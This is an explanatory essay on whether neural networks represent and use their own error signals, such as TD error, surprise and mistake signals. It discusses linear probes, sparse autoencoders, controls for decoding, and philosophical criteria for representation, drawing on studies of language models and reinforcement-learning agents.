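# Decodable versus used: testing whether neural networks represent their own error signals

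## Error signals, activations and probes

An error signal measures how far an outcome departed from a prediction or a standard. A thermostat computes one when it subtracts the room's temperature from the temperature on its dial. Engineers also use error signals to train neural networks, which are programs that turn inputs into outputs through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training program compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the network's constants, called weights, to shrink the difference. More recently, researchers have fitted simple statistical models to networks' internal numbers and reported error signals that a network seems to compute for itself while it runs. A good fit shows that the information is present, but it is harder to establish whether the network uses it.

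### Three error signals

Temporal-difference error, or TD error, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each situation, or state, s. The value is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the agent moves from s to a new state s' and collects a reward r. The TD error is

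δ = r + γV(s') − V(s),

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of what lies ahead. Take a state with V(s) = 0.6 and a move that ends the game with a reward of 1. Nothing follows a final state, so V(s') = 0 and δ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4: the game went better than the estimate. Without the reward, δ would have been −0.6. A learning agent corrects its estimate by some fraction of δ, and with a fraction of 0.1 the value of s rises from 0.6 to 0.64. An agent can also have a TD error with no reward in sight. If γ is 1, an unrewarded step from a state worth 0.6 to a state worth 0.9 gives δ = 0.3. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, describes how these errors travel backwards over repeated trials, from the reward to the earlier states that predict it. Schultz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the dopamine neurons of animals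 in 1997, and neuroscientists have taken an interest in the formula ever since.

Surprise measures how unlikely an observation was under the model's prior prediction. It suits language models well because they assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gave probability p to the token that appeared, the surprise is −log p. A token with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6 using natural logarithms, or 6.6 bits using logarithms to base 2, and a token with probability 1 has a surprise of zero. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 technical definitions of surprise, some of which measure how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. It places −log p in the family called prediction surprise, which measures the mismatch between a prediction and an observation.

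A mistake signal is activity inside a model that distinguishes its wrong answers or reasoning steps from its right ones. For example, a model might answer "17 × 6" with 112 on one occasion and 102 on another. If some internal quantity is higher after 112 than after 102, and the same difference holds across many other wrong and right answers, that quantity is a mistake signal. The experimenter judges which answers are right using an answer key that the model never sees.

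TD error, surprise and actual mistakes do not always coincide. TD error is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse, while surprise has only a size. A surprising token, such as a rare surname, may be correct. Language models also often give wrong answers that they rate as probable, and this case matters more for them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, always taking the most probable token at each step. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The probabilities of the answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Surprise therefore carries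 some information about mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for a mistake signal.

### Where experimenters look

When a network processes an input, each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the results on. These intermediate results are the network's activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input, so a signal about what has just happened has to appear in the activations.

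Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers at each token position, its residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the starting vector for the token. Attn_k is the contribution of layer k's attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and MLP_k is the contribution of a second module, which transforms information already at that position. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Because the layers only add, whatever layer 20 adds is still available at layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it, so the residual stream is the natural place to search for error signals. Many game-playing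 agents have no residual stream, so experimenters instead read an ordinary hidden layer, or the hidden state that a recurrent network carries from one time step to the next.

The usual instrument is a linear probe. The experimenter records the activations h on many inputs, notes the quantity of interest for each input, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

prediction = w·h + b

comes as close to the quantity as possible. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. With two activations, h = (2, −1), and a probe with w = (0.5, 0.3) and b = 0.1, the prediction is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. For a graded quantity such as TD error, the experimenter uses this number directly. For a yes-or-no quantity such as "this answer is wrong", a further function σ squeezes the number into a probability between 0 and 1. In geometric terms, the probe picks out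 a direction in the space of activations and measures how far h extends along it. The network's own weights play no part in the fitting and do not change.

A probe must be tested on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to fit it, because a probe with several thousand weights and only 100 examples to fit can match almost any set of labels, including random ones. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had language models write solutions to 100 mathematics problems and recorded the activations at the last token of each solution. They then trained a probe σ(w·h + b) to predict which solutions ended in a wrong answer. On 200 other problems, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.95 for Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-3B model, but the same procedure gave 0.74 for the larger Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. Other studies split a single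 dataset. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained their probes on 90% of the data and tested them on the remaining 10%.

When a probe successfully predicts a quantity on held-out data, that quantity is decodable from the activations. The probe's training labels can come from an answer key or from the model's own judgments. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on activations at the line break just after Gemma's answer to predict whether the model, when asked, would accept or reject that answer. Such a probe tracks the model's later verdict, which is often mistaken, so readers need to check which kind of label a reported "error" probe was trained on.

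Probes find only what the experimenter thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without a target. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector h as a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards the SAE for making the rebuilt vector ĥ close to the original and penalises large entries in z, so the SAE learns to represent each activation with few nonzero entries. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gets the same effect by keeping only the largest few entries and setting the others to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and an active latent adds its own fixed vector to ĥ.

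The SAE's latents come without labels, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose residual stream holds 8,192 numbers per token at each of 80 layers. They gave the model a simple choice task with rewards, all inside the prompt, and trained one SAE per layer. They also fitted a textbook reinforcement-learning algorithm to the model's choices, calculated the algorithm's TD errors, and searched for latents that correlated with them. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, or about a third of the variance. They call such features TD latents, but the label rests on a resemblance to errors calculated from the fitted algorithm, outside Llama.

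### Error in the trainer and error in the network

Much of the error in machine learning never enters a network's activations at all. Take the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013 and Jensen sets out step by step. The network receives a state s and returns Q(s, a), an estimate of the value of each possible action a. The agent acts, and the training program stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Later it draws a record at random and computes the loss

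L = ½ [Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q*(s', a'))]²,

where Q* is an older copy of the network and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. The bracket holds a TD error with its sign reversed. To obtain it, the program runs one copy of the network on s and the other on s', looks up r in the stored record and does the subtraction itself. It then changes the weights so as to reduce the loss. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and neither of the two forward passes here needs to contain δ.

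In actor-critic training, an actor chooses the actions and a critic estimates V. The training program gives each action an advantage, approximately r + γV(s') − V(s), and makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. This expression is identical to δ, but again the program evaluates it. Once training has ended, the actor can keep playing with no critic or advantage in the system. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, makes the corresponding point about a language model that Han and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to walk through a maze. The training reward was external to the model and updated its weights directly, without needing an internal representation. Williams allows that a model might also learn such a representation, but that would require separate evidence.

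To compute an error as it runs, a network must receive the outcome as an input and keep some trace of its earlier prediction until the outcome arrives. A basic DQN has no memory from one step to the next and does not receive the reward as an input. Some recurrent agents meet both conditions. Jensen trained one on a simple gambling task with two options, giving it its previous action and reward as inputs at each step. Its weights stayed fixed within an episode, yet it learned which option gave more reward, so the learning must have taken place in its activations. That alone does not show that the agent computed a TD error, since a running tally of wins for each option might also work. Researchers have to examine the internals of such agents to find out.

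A language model's surprise at a token can be computed both by the training program and by the network itself. During training, the program computes a loss of −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave it, and uses this surprise value to change the weights. At the next position, the network receives the token as input, and its attention modules can reach back to the activations from which it made its prediction, so it can also work out the surprise. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found signs that it does. They grouped the activations at layer 21 of an 80-layer Llama model by the surprise of the incoming token, and the group averages fell in order along a curve. Even if the two values are equal, the training loss can alter behaviour only later, through the weights, while an error in the activations can affect what the network does next and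 is the only one a probe can read.

The question also matters to people who study pleasure and displeasure, because several theories identify positive and negative feeling, or valence, with prediction error. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, equates joy with positive TD error and distress with negative TD error, and holds that surprise has no valence of its own. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, propose that valence is positive while free energy, a measure of the mismatch between expected and actual sensations, is falling, and negative while it is rising. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, collects 13 proposed indicators, at least three of which also involve learning signals or prediction errors. These theories tend to give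 the error a function. For Broekens, emotions provide feedback that changes future action, and for Joffily and Coricelli, valence regulates the speed of learning. A network may not meet these theories if it contains a decodable error but nothing in it responds to that error. However, *How mood tunes prediction*, which builds on the free-energy idea, expressly avoids a semantic reading of "error", so on that account a system might not have to represent its error as an error.

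Decoding an error signal from a network cannot establish whether the network uses it. Asvin G. and Lindsey remark that many of the quantities they could easily decode had little causal effect on the model's output. What further evidence would show that a network uses an error signal found by a probe?

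## What a successful probe shows

To get from a decodable error signal to a network that uses it, a researcher needs an argument like this one:

1. A probe recovers the error from the network's activations on held-out data.
2. So the activations carry information about the error.
3. A network uses any information that its activations carry in an easily accessible form.
4. So the network uses the error.

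The first line is an experimental result. The second follows from it if "carry information" means only that someone could predict the error from the activations. This does not mean that the network calculated the error, or that the probe found the error itself rather than a closely related quantity. The argument depends mostly on the third line's general claim about networks, which is false.

A probe can recover an error signal that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has two activations, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ equals the TD error, and the next layer computes its output as 3h₁ + 0·h₂. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the error perfectly, but changing h₂ doesn't affect the output. This can happen in larger networks without any zero weights, because the later weights only have to cancel along the direction the probe found. A transformer's residual stream makes such cases likely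 because it keeps what earlier layers added. Barez and colleagues call information that remains in this way "leftover".

Training does not reliably remove information that a network doesn't need. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment in which Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy altered a model's training data so that every example had the same value of some linguistic property. For instance, all the sentences might be in the past tense. Tracking the property could not help a model trained on such data, but probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations. Belinkov writes that "early work has largely taken for granted" the question of whether a model uses what a probe finds.

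One possible case of this kind involves error. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 weighs near rewards against distant ones, but one appendix deals with mistakes in reasoning. They built 1,250 chains of mathematical reasoning, two to four steps long, and planted errors in some of them, such as a wrong operator or an off-by-one result. They then trained probes on the activations at each step. A probe at layer 25 could detect with 95.3% accuracy whether the chain so far contained an error. Probes were much less accurate at detecting whether the current step was the corrupted one, peaking at 73.8%. Yet they report that the error state "barely affects output confidence".

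The researchers draw no causal conclusion in either direction, and note that showing the error state drives behaviour would require intervening on the activations. The evidence that the model ignores the error is also fairly weak, because a model might respond to an earlier error by changing what it writes next without becoming less confident. And because the researchers wrote the errors into the text themselves, the probe may partly detect odd-looking text. Its accuracy was already 82.3% at layer 5. A comparison with shuffled labels ruled out chance, but not cues in the wording.

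### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have argued over the same inference for years. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named it the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By the paper's definition, an internal state represents something only if it plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. Under the dictum, then, successful decoding is strong evidence that the system uses the decoded information.

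The best defence of probing is that it can show what format information is in. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a linear decoder computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a single neuron can. If a linear decoder can recover a piece of information, so could a downstream neuron with enough connections. Neuroscientists call such information explicit. The retina's signals contain everything the brain needs to tell cats from dogs, but not in explicit form, because no weighted sum of them would sort new pictures correctly. If a later region holds the distinction explicitly, some earlier processing must have made it explicit, and it is reasonable to suspect that the brain did this for a purpose.

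This defence is even stronger for artificial networks. A unit in the next layer typically begins by computing w·h + b, the same formula as the probe. The experimenter can also record every activation exactly, whereas a brain scanner averages over many thousands of neurons.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that researchers rarely know what information a decoder has used. For example, most cells in the brain's visual area MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1, another visual area, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet decoders recover motion more reliably from scans of V1, apparently because of a directional bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order. Probes of artificial neural networks avoid the problems that come from scanners, but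 they will also use any difference that happens to separate the conditions.

The next layer also may not use information that it could read. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say only that downstream neurons "might" use the information. The evidence from language models is mixed. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that the easier a property was to extract from a model, the more the model's predictions agreed with it. He also cites Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties that probes had decoded well and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much.

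Decoding is therefore evidence of use, but other evidence can override it. Its strength depends on how often a probe would succeed on a network that did not use the error. For example, if probes succeed on 95% of the networks that use an error signal and 10% of those that do not, a successful probe raises the probability of use from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If probes also succeed on 80% of the networks that do not use the signal, the probability rises only to 54%. These figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect TD error to be closer to the second case.

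### Why error is cheap to decode

TD error is a weighted sum of three quantities, and a linear probe can compute any weighted sum of the things it can read. Suppose that a single activation vector h carries the reward, the value of the new state and the value of the old state, each in linear form. Leaving out the constants,

r = a·h, V(s') = c·h, V(s) = b·h.

Substituting these into the definition of TD error gives

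δ = r + γV(s') − V(s) = (a + γc − b)·h.

The right-hand side is a linear probe with the weight vector a + γc − b. An experimenter who fits a probe to δ will find this vector or another that fits equally well, even if no part of the network subtracts one value from another. For example, let three units hold a reward of 1, a new value of 0.2 and an old value of 0.6. With γ = 1, a probe with weights (1, 1, −1) outputs 0.6, which is the correct TD error. But the network might use the first unit to keep a tally of rewards and the second to choose its next move, and the third might hold a value left over from the previous step.

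Some reinforcement-learning agents come close to meeting these conditions by design. If the agent's value estimate is a linear readout of its last hidden layer, as is common, then V(s') is linear in h. An agent that receives its latest reward as an input may well encode that reward linearly too. The only remaining requirement is that h retain some trace of the previous value estimate.

However, a difference may not be decodable even when both of its parts are. Successive values are often almost equal, so small decoding errors can be large relative to the difference between them. Suppose V(s) and V(s') each have a variance of 1, and linear probes recover 95% of each. If the recovered parts are identical, the difference V(s') − V(s) consists entirely of the missing 5% of each, and no linear probe can recover any of it. A successful TD-error probe is therefore not a trivial result, but the first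 explanation to rule out is that the probe itself computed the error from separately encoded parts.

A network could represent both its own answer and the correct answer linearly without a linear probe being able to detect its mistakes. Suppose we write the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, followed by the correct answer, as +1 or −1. The model is wrong when the two numbers differ, as in (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). No weighted sum can separate these two cases from (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), because both pairs of points have the same midpoint. A nonlinear probe, however, can compare the two answers itself, and so can the experimenter.

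Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used both methods. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B 800 additions, such as 327 + 471, and it got half of them wrong. They recorded the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model answered, and trained some probes to predict the first digit of Gemma's answer and others to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the last few layers, the best probes of both kinds were more than 90% accurate. If the probes for the true digit were wrong on fewer than 10% of all the additions, they must have been right on roughly 80% or more of the additions that Gemma got wrong.

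To check whether those probes had simply learned to add, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to recover the digits of the two numbers in the question, with 88% to 100% accuracy. The true sum became decodable only much deeper in the network. They conclude that the deeper layers probably contain partial and noisy information about the sum, which the probes refine and Gemma fails to decode fully.

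Sun and colleagues then built five error detectors. Three use two separately trained probes, one for Gemma's digit and one for the true digit, and signal an error when the predictions differ. Another trains two probes together and converts the difference between their outputs into a probability. The last is a small network with a hidden layer, trained directly on whether Gemma's digit was right. Most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy and some approached 95%, where guessing would give 50%. Each detector can compare the digits itself, so it could succeed even if Gemma represented only the two digits. The same is true of a later experiment, which applied a detector to the steps of word problems and correctly flagged 178 wrong steps. The researchers then prompted Gemma to redo the flagged steps, and with the best prompts it corrected 11.8% of the wrong ones. The response to the error came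 from outside the model, through the detector and the new prompt.

### Separating error from reward

A probe can also look successful when the network carries only part of the error. The last step of a game, where δ = r − V(s), shows this most simply. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and that the agent wins half of its games. The variance of the reward is then 0.25. Suppose also that the agent's values have a variance of 0.04 and are calibrated, which means that it wins 70% of the games it values at 0.7, and so on. For calibrated values, the covariance of r and V(s) equals the variance of V(s), so

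Var(δ) = 0.25 − 2(0.04) + 0.04 = 0.21,

Cov(r, δ) = 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

The correlation between the reward and the TD error is therefore 0.21/√(0.25 × 0.21) = √(1 − 0.16), or about 0.92. A network that encoded wins and losses but had no expectations would contain a signal that accounts for 84% of the variance in δ. A high correlation is poor evidence that a network represents a prediction error unless the agent's expectations vary a lot. The same concern applies to the TD latents in Llama as long as a correlation is the only evidence for them.

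Dopamine research has had to deal with this problem too, because a neuron that simply responds to juice will correlate with any prediction error that includes the juice. The remedy is to test for the effects of outcome and expectation separately. The experimenter fits

signal = β₀ + β₁r + β₂V(s)

and checks both coefficients. A reward signal has a positive β₁ and a β₂ of zero. An error signal has a positive β₁ and a negative β₂ of the same size. Put more concretely, the experimenter looks only at games that the agent won and asks whether the signal is weaker after an expected win than after an unexpected one. The TD error is 0.3 after a win from a state worth 0.7, and 0.7 after a win from a state worth 0.3, whereas a reward signal is the same both times.

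| Signal in the example above | Effect of reward, value held fixed | Effect of value, reward held fixed | Correlation with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | +1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| r − ½V(s) | +1 | −½ | 0.98 |
| r − V(s) | +1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| −V(s) | 0 | −1 | 0.00 |

The bottom row shows why the experimenter has to fit both terms together. When values are calibrated, the agent's expectation is uncorrelated with its error, so looking at the expectation alone would reveal nothing. Earlier in a game, the fit also needs a separate term for the value of the next state, and the coefficients on r, V(s') and V(s) should be in the ratio 1 : γ : −1.

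This test is most informative for a signal the experimenter did not construct, such as a single unit or an SAE latent. If such a signal rises with reward and falls with expectation, the network itself has combined the two. A probe trained on δ will also pass whenever reward and value are both linearly decodable, because its weights can subtract value from reward. If a supervised probe fails the test, it recovered only the reward, but if it passes, the subtraction may have been done by either the network or the probe.

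### Other controls

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed an influential control for the possibility that a probe might memorise its training examples instead of finding something in the activations. They gave words random labels and trained the same kind of probe on them, a task it could learn only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on random labels, the 95% largely reflects the probe's ability to memorise. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low selectivity. Belinkov's review notes that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to whole sentences. It is also harder to apply to errors, because an error depends on both a prediction and an outcome. Selectivity also guards only against memorising, so a probe that recovers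 only the reward could have excellent selectivity and still be mislabelled as an error probe.

Another control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Belinkov reports that a probe can decode a lot of information even from random features. This baseline is demanding for error signals, because an untrained recurrent agent that receives its reward as an input may well preserve the reward in a readable form. In the example above, that alone would give a correlation of about 0.92. Only the improvement over the untrained network can reflect anything the agent learned.

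The main worry with a probe for mistakes is that it may detect only how hard the question is. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones wrong. A probe that detected only whether a question was hard would separate wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.77, although it would have no information about any particular answer. The choice of held-out data can partly fix this. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that a decoder that can tell cats from dogs in new recordings of responses to the same photographs may have learned the photographs. Similarly, an error probe tested on new attempts at problems from its training data may have learned which problems are hard. Testing on new problems prevents this memorising, but the probe could still pick up general signs of difficulty. A stricter test compares right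 and wrong attempts at the same problem, where a probe that detected only difficulty would score 0.5.

A model's written text can also reveal its mistakes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 solve hard mathematics problems, and trained a probe on the hidden states (activations) to predict whether the final answer was right. They also trained a classifier on eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while the text classifier reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead was real, but it was smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand a probe would need to count as using information in the hidden states.

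They also tried to find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable. To label these steps, they restarted the model from many points in each failed solution, 4 to 16 times per point, and looked for the step after which it almost never reached the right answer. These steps tended to come late, with a median position 70% of the way through for the 4B model, so a rule that guessed a fixed fraction of the solution's length did quite well. On a test set of 2,289 failed solutions, probes trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes did beat it under one of two training settings, which suggests the activations contain a little information beyond length.

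Another result from this experiment suggests that a set of activations may not contain a single error signal. Subhnil and colleagues compared pairs of failed solutions, one unrecoverable and one that the model could still have rescued on another try. For the 8B model, a probe trained on final answers gave the unrecoverable solution the higher predicted chance of being correct in 76% of pairs. A second probe, trained on how often the restarted model succeeded, did so in only 40%. The two probes read the same layers but tended to rank the two kinds of failure in opposite orders. They also differed in several design details, so their training labels may not fully explain the disagreement.

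Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states added to a tougher baseline, which combined the prompt, the response, its format, its token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, and an error was an identifier that did not exist. The hidden states alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.915, but the baseline reached 0.971, and adding the hidden states raised it only to 0.975. In a multiple-choice task, the hidden states alone reached 0.792 but raised the baseline from 0.769 to 0.808. The hidden states added less in the task where they performed better alone, so the high AUROC that Yuan and colleagues obtained from one small model is hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind.

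Incremental value measures information, though, and is less directly related to use. Suppose a model responds to an internal mistake signal by hedging its wording and giving its answer a lower probability. The baseline would then already contain the effects of the signal, and adding the activations might barely improve prediction. A large gain means that the activations contain error information that the output does not reveal, which is little evidence that the model acts on it. So a small gain is a reason to discount a high standalone AUROC, but it is not evidence against use.

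### Why a failed probe does not show absence

Barez and colleagues list two opposite misuses of probes: taking high accuracy as proof that a model uses a property, and taking low accuracy as proof that the property is missing. The arithmetic experiment shows why the second is a mistake. Sun and colleagues tried a linear probe that computes a single number, w·h + b, and rounds it to the nearest digit, and it performed poorly at every layer. Three other probes reached about 92% accuracy when predicting Gemma's answer from the same activations: one designed for digits arranged in a circle, a logistic probe and a small neural network.

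The geometry explains the difference. In Gemma's deeper layers, the digits from 0 to 9 lie roughly on a circle, about 36 degrees apart, with 9 next to 0. Along the direction from the centre towards 0, the digits 1 and 9 both lie at 0.81 of the radius, since the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81. A probe that measures position along this direction cannot tell 1 from 9, and turning the direction only makes it confuse other digits. The logistic probe avoids this by learning ten directions, one for each digit, and choosing the digit with the highest score. Each score is still a weighted sum that the next layer could have computed, so the information was readily available and the other probe failed because it used the wrong formula.

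Probes can also fail because the experimenter used activations from the wrong layer or step. The probe that detected errors in Qwen's reasoning chains with 95.3% accuracy at layer 25 had 50% accuracy at layer 0. When Subhnil and colleagues searched for unrecoverable steps, the activations they had stored for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the solutions. Their labels were also noisy because they estimated them from a few restarts. They accept that the hidden states may still contain the location of the failure in a form that their probes did not recover.

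A network may even use information that a linear probe cannot find. In the yes-or-no example, a linear probe for mistakes would do no better than chance on a balanced set of cases, even though the activations contain both answers. The next layers can compute more than the probe's single weighted sum, so they could compare the two answers and change the output whenever the answers differ.

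## What it means for a network to use an error signal

A network uses an error signal when the information in the signal affects its later computation. For example, three game-playing agents might each have an activation e that equals the TD error after every move. In the first agent, every later weight on e is zero, so e has no effect. The second agent slows down whenever e is far from zero, so an unexpected win slows it as much as an unexpected loss. The third agent adds 0.1e to its stored value for the state it has just left, so positive errors raise the value, negative errors lower it, and larger errors change it more. The signal is decodable in all three agents and the last two use it, but only the third uses it as an error.

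To establish that a network uses an error signal, the experimenter has to show that an intervention's effect on the output comes from the error information in particular. An effect alone isn't enough, because overwriting a whole layer with random numbers would wreck an agent's play whatever information the layer held.

### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued about when an internal state represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions into experiments on language models. Her method splits a network at some layer. The layers up to that point produce an activation vector h, and the layers after it, the downstream system, turn h into an output. The activations represent a property of the input if they meet these criteria:

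1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't insist that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

A probe that succeeds on held-out data satisfies the information criterion. To test for use, Harding defines an "ablate" intervention, which changes h so that probes for the property become less certain. For example, a probe might give a 95% chance that an answer is wrong before the intervention and 50% after it, which raises the uncertainty (entropy) of its prediction from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits what it has lost. A model might continue "the man with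 the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Without information about whether the subject is singular, it should divide the probability more evenly between "is" and "are". If it switched to "was" instead, the intervention probably damaged something else.

The intervention has to reduce the information that the downstream system decodes, but researchers don't know in advance how that system decodes it. Suppose a network writes the same error along two directions, u and v, and the next layer reads only v. A probe might decode the error from u. Deleting u would then make the probe fail without affecting the network, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the error was unused. Harding therefore requires the intervention to work against every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the downstream system. In practice, researchers can train several probes,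 including new ones after the deletion, and check whether any still succeeds.

The intervention must also leave the other information in the activation vector unchanged. Let h = (1, 1), and suppose the network reads the error with weights (1, 0) and the difficulty of the question with weights (0.6, 0.8). The error is 1 and the difficulty is 1.4. Setting the first activation to zero removes the error, but it also lowers the difficulty to 0.8. If the model then hedges less, either change could be the reason. Harding's control condition requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions before and after the intervention. Experimenters can't check every other property, so she suggests probing for those that feature in rival explanations and comparing the results with random interventions of the same size. Experiments can only approximate these conditions, and she treats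 their support for a claim about representation as a matter of degree.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter shifts the activations towards the truth and checks whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting its activations towards "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence. The same test works for a mistake signal that is high after a right answer. If the model withdraws the answer, but keeps it when the signal is lowered, then the model acted on a false alarm.

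Harding defines use relative to a task. A model might, for example, use its error signal only to apologise. Removing the signal would then not change the model's accuracy, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would miss the use. An experiment that finds no effect is therefore evidence against use only to the extent that its measurements could have detected one.

### Does an unused signal represent anything?

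Many philosophers include use in their accounts of representation because they think information alone can't determine what a state is about. The simplest informational theories, associated with Fred Dretske, hold that a state represents whatever it carries information about. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains the standard objection. A person's "horse" state switches on when they see a horse, but also when they see a cow at night. The state carries information about "horse or cow at night", so on this theory it is accurate both times, even though the person mistook the cow for a horse. The same problem arises for error signals. If a unit is active after wrong answers and after oddly worded right ones, an informational theory has trouble explaining why the unit represents "wrong" rather than "wrong or oddly worded".

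Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the consumer, the part of the system that reads the state and acts on it, and at why the consumer came to act that way. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function. Similarly, a network might revise its answer whenever the unit is active, and training might have preserved this behaviour because it fixed wrong answers. The unit would then represent wrong answers, and its responses to oddly worded right answers would be false alarms. Nicholas Shea's theory, as Harding describes it, counts a correlation as content when it helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has stabilised. On both views, an error signal that nothing in the network reads doesn't represent error, however accurately a probe recovers it. Not every function-based theory requires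 use for content, though, because some emphasise the mechanism that produces the state.

A defender of the informational view can reply that a state can have content without being used, just as a letter has meaning before anyone opens it. To allow for mistakes, the defender can say that a state's content depends on what it correlates with under favourable conditions, such as daylight, and count later departures as errors. Critics will ask what makes those conditions the right ones, if not the state's function. One commenter on the dialogue rejects functions but still relies on use, arguing that taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads to a false prediction about what a flashlight would reveal.

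This dispute affects whether we should say that a network "represents" an error signal it doesn't use. It matters less to experimenters, who still have to find out whether the network uses the signal even if they accept the informational view.

### Hard cases

The first agent's TD error is an unused by-product, like the sound of the heart. A doctor can learn a lot about the heart's pumping by listening, but the sound doesn't help circulate the blood.

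Experimenters often read a signal from a network and act on it themselves. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studies how language models respond when a user challenges an answer. In one experiment, the researchers built gates that predicted whether the model's first answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.81, and steered the model towards keeping its answer only where the gate predicted that it was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. Even a large gain would not have shown that the model used a mistake signal, because the gate supplied the link between correctness and behaviour. A claim about use has to specify whether it concerns the model alone or the model with its monitor.

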